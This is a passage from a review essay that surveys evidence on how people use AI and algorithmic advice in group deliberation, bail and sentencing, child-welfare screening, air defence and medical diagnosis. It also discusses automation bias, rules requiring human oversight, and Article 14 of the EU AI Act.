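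### How a facilitator can move money

Consensus hardly changed, but some allocations did. The share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% that each charity in a round would get from an equal split. An agreement score can't show such a shift, because three people can agree on 25% as completely as on 30%.

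Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators turned proposals into anchors by repeating them. Suppose one member proposes giving 10% to a charity, another proposes 35%, and the third hasn't decided. If the facilitator then writes that the proposals so far are 10% and 35%, a passing remark becomes one of two formal options, and the third member may settle on something in between. Consistent with this, the facilitators tended to cause larger shifts for charities on which unassisted groups differed more.

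Anchoring could easily move a single group, but across many groups, unusually high and low proposals should roughly cancel out. Anchoring would lower a charity's average only if most of the unusual proposals for it were low. That may have been true of the Global Fund for Women, perhaps because some members wanted to give it nothing. A better test would be to have the facilitator repeat only a random selection of proposals, then measure whether those had more influence than the rest.

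The analysis of individual charities was also exploratory. It covered nine charities and two strategies, and any of the 18 comparisons could show a difference by chance. The two shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. But members of the same group usually ended up with almost identical allocations, so three members provide little more information than one. If the test counted them as independent, a reported p-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06.

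There was no human facilitator for comparison. A person who summarised the discussion might have anchored the group in the same way. But different people would probably not all push groups in the same direction, whereas copies of one AI facilitator might.

### Facts that only one member knows

Members of real committees often know different things. A hidden-profile task reproduces this by giving each member facts that favour a worse option, while all the facts together favour a better one.

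Suppose the three officials reviewing a detention in the earlier example all know two reasons to detain the defendant, a pending case and an earlier conviction. Each also knows one reason to release him that the others don't: his new job, the hospital stay that made him miss a court date, or his sister's offer to drive him to court. If every reason counts equally, each official sees two reasons to detain and one to release, but together they know two reasons to detain and three to release. If they voted immediately, all three would choose detention, so no disagreement would show them that they were missing information.

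In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave a task of this kind to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. The researchers scored each city on ten facts, counting a favourable fact as +1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0. On all ten facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

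Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an ordinary participant or GPT-4o. The facilitators had none of the facts. Their job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
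| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator, GPT-4o, mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI seems to have done this mainly by drawing in quiet members. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. The human facilitators had no professional training, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than an expert.

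The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, and with about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Compared with no help, the AI facilitator's true effect could plausibly range from 23 percentage points fewer correct choices to seven points more.

Across all conditions, about 26% of groups chose Eldoron, the correct city, which is worse than the 33% expected from picking at random. Yet in 254 of the 281 groups, all the members named the same city as the group's decision, and participants generally thought they had performed well. An observer could not have inferred from the members' agreement or satisfaction that most groups had chosen wrongly.

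Alsobay and colleagues also examined how the facts a group mentioned related to its choice. Each extra point for Eldoron was associated with about 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each point that Myloria lost was associated with roughly double the odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that information about Myloria, the early favourite, mattered more than information about its rivals. Asking each member for a drawback of the leading option might help more than asking everyone to share whatever they know.

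Eldoron was the best choice if every fact counted equally, but a group that cared much more about transport than about the weather could reasonably have preferred another city. Few groups probably chose Myloria for such a reason, though, because the researchers had arranged the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member from the start. The experiment measured information sharing and accuracy, but not speed, because every group had to stay for the full ten minutes.

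### AI that argues against the majority

A traditional way to bring out drawbacks is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option. People in this role may not believe what they are arguing, and they can make enemies if they challenge someone powerful. An AI system has no job to lose, so it might raise objections that a junior employee would keep quiet about.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. Participants believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay, so disagreeing seemed risky for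 the junior.

Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature. The table shows juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private messages |
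|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier with the process when the AI made its own arguments, and one said that its dissent made them feel less alone. But when the AI passed on juniors' views, the juniors felt less safe and more marginalised than with no AI. Seniors often ignored the AI's messages because they came from a machine, so the juniors saw their own ideas ignored.

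The AI changed perceptions more than decisions. About 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference, and the counterarguments had little effect on decisions. Juniors who could send private messages wrote somewhat more in the discussion, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

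The tasks had no right answer, so a group that followed the seniors and chose the safe option by three to one may have decided sensibly. But the ratings don't show whether the seniors understood what the bold option offered before they rejected it, which is what matters for the trade-off. The version with private messages could even make their understanding worse, because seniors who think a program is producing routine objections have no reason to ask about them, as they would if they knew a colleague disagreed.

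In the charity experiment, by contrast, people's proposals seem to have gained weight from being repeated. One possible reason is that the facilitators there summarised proposals that members had already made openly, while this AI hid that the objection came from a person. An experiment could test this by posting the same objection with and without the words "a member of the group thinks".

### Reflection before a discussion

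An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or making work a requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

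Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes chatting with an AI instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Like cognitive forcing, the questions made people think first, but no recommendation followed.

A language model then scored the messages in each discussion for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means that about 62% of the AI groups did better than the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written their answers. Writing alone had no detectable benefit over the video.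 The AI had a clear benefit only in groups whose members had opposing views.

The reflection therefore seems to have improved the arguments. But the same model, Gemma 4 31B, both asked the questions and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of reasoning its questions encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with a second model's and had people check 108 messages. They report that the scoring was consistent, which reduces this concern.

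Better arguments did not lead to more changes of mind. Between the start and the end, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the AI, 0.76 among those who wrote and 0.79 among those who watched the video. The AI mainly made some of the change happen earlier. During the seven minutes before the discussion, 30% of the AI group changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writing group and 17% of the video group. The video group then changed more during the discussion.

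Talking to the AI also led people to report more empathy for their opponents and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than writing did. Most of the differences between the three groups had faded by the end of the discussion, perhaps because hearing from a real opponent has a similar effect.

People's ratings of their own understanding are hard to interpret, though. Those who wrote their answers rated their understanding of the policy lower than those who watched the video did, and the gap remained after the discussion. Seven minutes of trying to explain the policy more likely showed the writers how little they knew about it than reduced their knowledge, in which case their lower rating was more accurate. A better test would ask people to name the main thing each side would give up, such as health coverage for some patients under a work requirement.

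The video was a fair way to keep the waiting time equal, but the experiment did not compare reflection with seven more minutes of discussion, which a committee could choose instead. The groups also had no decision to make, so it is unclear whether better arguments would have led to better decisions.

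## Field evidence from courts, public services and air defence

Field studies add the real stakes, experience and accountability that laboratory experiments lack. But researchers usually can't choose at random who gets advice, so something other than the advice may have caused a change in decisions. Official records of decisions also rarely include the reasoning behind them.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk tools in criminal justice, most of it American. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it doesn't show that judges understand the trade-offs behind the advice.

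### A randomised trial in Dane County

The fixed formula for bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. It starts from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence.

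*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county tested it from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not influence the number, so cases were assigned effectively at random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job or family.

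Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases, all heard by one judge, and report that the judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of them. The table, calculated from their counts, shows that this figure matches only the cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |
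| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice removed almost a fifth of the disagreements. It moved the judge towards cash bail for some defendants and away from it for others, so the overall rate hardly changed, but somewhat different people had to pay.

Mistakes are visible only when the judge was lenient. Random assignment helps because both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If fewer people in the group with advice got a signature bond and went on to offend, the judge must have denied one to more of the people who would have offended.

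In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 22.4% of cases without the advice ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, compared with 21.3% of cases with it. Signature bonds with no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the advice and 53.1% of cases with it. These figures imply about 1.7 percentage points fewer mistakes with the advice, but chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant change in accuracy.

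Those data cover only about 40% of the trial. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), again found modest changes in decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. The share of all defendants who committed a new crime was 28% with the tool and 27% without it, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

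Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of an effect on crime. The scores were poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and bail seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If that is right, even excellent advice could hardly have reduced crime, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence of how well the judge used the advice. The published results also don't cover how long the judge deliberated or whether the judge knew what trade-off the formula made.

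### Why the tool was harsher than the judge

The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the formula would have produced more false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail. Their test of the language model Llama 3 gave the same result.

As the error-cost rule implies, more false positives make a tool worse only if those errors are bad enough. The researchers therefore calculated how bad a false positive must be, relative to a false negative, for the judge to do better than the tool. For violent crime, the judge did better if we count an unnecessary cash bail as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence. For missed court dates, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. Below those ratios the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better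 at any ratio.

James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to be set too harshly and predicted misbehaviour too often. He and Imai argued that recalibration could fix this. A higher cut-off would reduce unnecessary cash bail. But defendants with high and low scores for missing court missed court at similar rates, and a new cut-off can't make such a score better at telling them apart. It would mostly lead to fewer false predictions of misbehaviour and more failures to predict it. How harsh the tool should be therefore depends largely on which error the county would rather make. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers misconduct harmful enough.

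### What Virginia's judges added

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for recommending that they be kept out of prison. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Since the two groups had nearly the same risk, the recommendation evidently influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who qualified.

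Many of the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. The tool made young defendants four percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool.

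A judge can depart from the tool in this way without misjudging anyone's risk. Suppose a 20-year-old man has a 70% risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old man has a 55% risk. The judge thinks a needless prison term is three times as bad as a missed chance to prevent a crime for the younger man, but equally bad for the older man. She would therefore imprison the younger man only if his risk were above 75%, and the older man only if his were above 50%. So she imprisons the older man and spares the younger, although the tool rates the younger man as the higher risk. A study that scored her only on preventing crime would count this as a mistake. The example leaves out punishment, which is another purpose of sentencing.

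Some departures do not reflect a defensible aim. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial gaps grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, though not detectably across the state as a whole.

The tool shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones without changing the total, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges' use of the tool seemed to decline over the years. One limit was that reoffending was hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

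Judges could resist the tool without knowing much about it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with the risk tool they used, and 22% were slightly familiar or unfamiliar with it. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may take a high score as new information about the defendant's character. She might then count his youth against him by relying on the score and in his favour in her own judgement, without noticing the conflict.

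### Blame and bad overrides

Kentucky's recommendation had a clearer effect on decisions. In the months before the June 2011 law, judges released only 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, according to McKay. The law raised such releases by about half. It also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and she therefore attributes a smaller increase, 30 to 40%, to the recommendation alone.

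Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low-risk, yet releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, and it fits her explanation that the law shielded them from blame.

Something similar may have happened in Virginia with sex offences. The state designed that part of its guidelines to allow longer sentences for high-risk people, but sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they treated leniently offended again.

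The cover that lenient recommendations gave judges did not help all defendants equally. Albright reports in slides on the Kentucky study that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society reports that the Kentucky and Virginia reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration rates is compatible with Albright's result, because a defendant who gets money bail may pay it and go home.

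*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other legitimate aims are a weaker justification for their overrides than they were in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe later results from the same project. The better judges seemed to respond to useful facts that the tool lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 62 judges, but the project shows why frequent overrides don't prove careful deliberation.

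### Child-welfare scores with missing facts

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items in public records. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

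A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, often because the software recorded a family's past contacts as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study overreliance, since deliberately giving staff false scores would be unethical. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had been shown.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They also sent 66% of all the calls that the system marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those it marked by mistake. Staff did take the tool into account, because their decisions moved closer to the correct scores after it was introduced. They sent 71% of the calls that truly qualified as mandatory for investigation, up from 58% before.

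De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether staff agreed with the score the model should have produced, not whether they were right about the child. Later visits do support the staff's judgement. Among investigated families whose calls had a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half for services when the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the social workers may have seen the same family history as the staff, so their decisions were not a fully independent check.

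Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, though the difference was clear only among the highest scores. The investigation rate was also higher for calls mistakenly labelled mandatory (57%) than for all calls (45%). Deference or reluctance to ask a supervisor may explain some of that gap, but these families may also have had a higher risk than average. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, but a missed one can leave a child in danger, so staff who consider the second error worse would be right to correct scores that are too low more readily.

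### Judges who ignored a tool

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that had almost no influence. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several other officials for *Ghosting the Machine*, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool, so general distrust of algorithms was not the main reason.

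The tool was supposed to help judges decide when to order a background report, which might show that a defendant was a good candidate for an alternative to prison. But counties already had their own customs about ordering reports, and the state informed judges poorly about the tool. After years of public criticism, the sentencing commission had also removed most of what the tool displayed. Judges saw "NA" if a defendant's risk was typical and "Additional Information" if it was either low or high, with no indication of which.

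Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about such tools than most, which makes their indifference more striking. Resistance was also a limited safeguard, since the judges avoided overreliance by getting nothing from the tool. They were no more explicit than before about how they balanced punishment and alternatives.

### What professionals had that volunteers lacked

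Experience probably helped the hotline staff do well. They had made these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. They had also heard the call and had time to look things up. Having a second source of information can't fully explain their performance, because Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed wrong instructions. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public likewise suggests that people who are good at a task are harder to mislead about it.

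Virginia's judges already had a settled view about how to treat young people. The volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment changed how much weight they gave to risk after seeing a score, perhaps because they had never had to decide how much risk should count. A long professional tradition may protect a person's risk threshold from this kind of shift in a way that general intelligence or good intentions don't.

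These protections may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work with a tool already in place will learn to judge cases without it. Spatola found that reliance on direct answers grows, but use of the tool in Virginia declined, apparently because judges found it unhelpful. Spatola also points to heavy workloads and productivity targets, under which officials can save time by agreeing with a system instead of questioning it.

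### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Soldiers who operate air defences may have none of the hotline staff's advantages. The Patriot, an American system, detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

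According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry, a symbol on the air defence crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The crew had very little contrary evidence to overlook when they accepted the machine's wrong classification, so the case is less clearly one of automation bias than it looks. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the missing reply seemed to confirm the threat. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

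Earlier decisions about software and training also contributed. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land met the criteria. The army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

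The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriots could engage, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system caught every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would give nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be wrong. Trusting the alarms could still be right in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

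Firing early protects a battery from a real missile but endangers friendly aircraft. Engineers and commanders had largely settled that trade-off through the software, the rules for firing and the training. The crew could technically refuse to fire, but they had one minute and almost no information to weigh the risks differently. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would have made little difference without the changes it also recommended to the software, displays and training.

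### Whether requiring human oversight helps

Many governments respond to the risk of faulty algorithms by requiring a person to make or review the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and guidance documents from around the world. European data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that use facial recognition.

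Green argues that these rules rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably. The rules may then do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who was supposed to notice. In a bail case, a county could defend a badly designed formula by pointing out that the judge was free to ignore it.

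Instead of letting algorithms decide alone, he would require an agency to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. This would make the choice between errors public at the point where someone makes it. A Dane County resident could object that the formula is too harsh in general, which is hard for a judge who deals with one defendant at a time.

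The best reply to Green is that approval in advance can't catch a fault that appears later. The hotline study supports this, because staff in Allegheny County limited the damage from such a fault. The Dane County judge also made fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions than the formula would have. People who review individual cases can notice facts that no agency foresaw, so even weak human review may be much better than none.

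But the same study shows why reviewing individual cases is not enough and someone also has to examine the system as a whole. Staff corrected many individual scores but apparently didn't discover the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the tool had displayed the facts it used, though they also warn that such a display could have discouraged staff from checking the original records. Green's critique also applies when people don't defer too much. If most judges make worse decisions when they override a tool, as Angelova and colleagues found, a right to override it is a poor guarantee of quality even where judges use that right often.

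### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include certain systems for courts, policing and access to public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

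Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since teaching students about it in Skitka's second experiment reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Overseers also need enough time and information to use their power to disregard an output. Article 26 helps somewhat by requiring organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 goes further and requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

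Article 14 doesn't set a test of success, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. A developer could provide a warning about automation bias and a button to reject the output, and users could still accept nearly everything. The Article also doesn't specifically require developers to disclose how a recommendation weighs one error against another, although a strict reading of the duty to make outputs interpretable might cover this. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like the Patriot.

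The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including those in justice and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices.

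## Trials and reader studies with clinicians

Researchers have tested AI advice more thoroughly in medicine than in the courts, mainly through reader studies and randomized trials in live care. In a reader study, clinicians judge prepared cases, such as old scans, with and without a system's advice. Because the researchers know the right answers and the decisions don't affect patients, they can include wrong advice on purpose and count how often clinicians follow it. In a trial in live care, researchers randomly assign clinicians or patients to work with or without the system and then follow the patients. Deliberately misleading a doctor about a real patient would be unethical, so researchers running these trials can only study the mistakes the system makes on its own.

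Reader studies often contain far more disease than a clinic does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in only a few women per thousand. A reader who expects cancer in half the scans has good reason to flag a scan on weaker evidence, so a reader study is a poor guide to the balance of misses and false alarms in practice.

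### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known study of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

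| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that tested the AI only on cases it got right could therefore conclude that beginners with AI are as good as experts, and discover its mistake only when the system failed. However, the figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without AI, and few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

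Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, especially since the experts in the mammogram study were affected.

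### Heat maps on X-rays

An image explanation colours the parts of a scan that most affected the system's answer, which should in principle reveal when the system relies on the wrong part. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. When clinicians saw predictions and explanations from an ordinary model, their diagnoses were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI. When they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their diagnoses were 11.3 points less accurate than without AI, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

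According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians saw images showing that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a coloured patch shows only which area influenced the model's output. The clinician has to work out how that area affected the output and whether it matters to the diagnosis, which may be no easier than reading the X-ray.

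Image explanations also seem to add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an image explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, which fits the small average benefit of explanations in the pooled experiments described earlier.

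### Doctors with a language model

A language model can discuss a whole case instead of marking a scan. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians who could use the model and 74% for those with conventional resources. Those with the model took 519 seconds per case, and those without it took 565. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

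Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one from 2025 in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, from 2026, diagnoses improved whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

None of this shows what happens when the model is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial to test this, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations.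 For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound for everyone. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points on the other three. That is a large effect, given that consulting the AI was optional and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

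All the participants had 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that this training did not make them immune to flawed advice, but it can't show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so some physicians given flawed advice may still have done as well as they would have alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

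A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system. All 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

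A traffic light shows a busy doctor which cases to check, so it is more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But the result may overstate how well it works, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. When all the models miss the same error, the light may be green, and a doctor who has learned to rely on it may check even less.

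### Reasoning, lists and citations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting a model's answer. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Match with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
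|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

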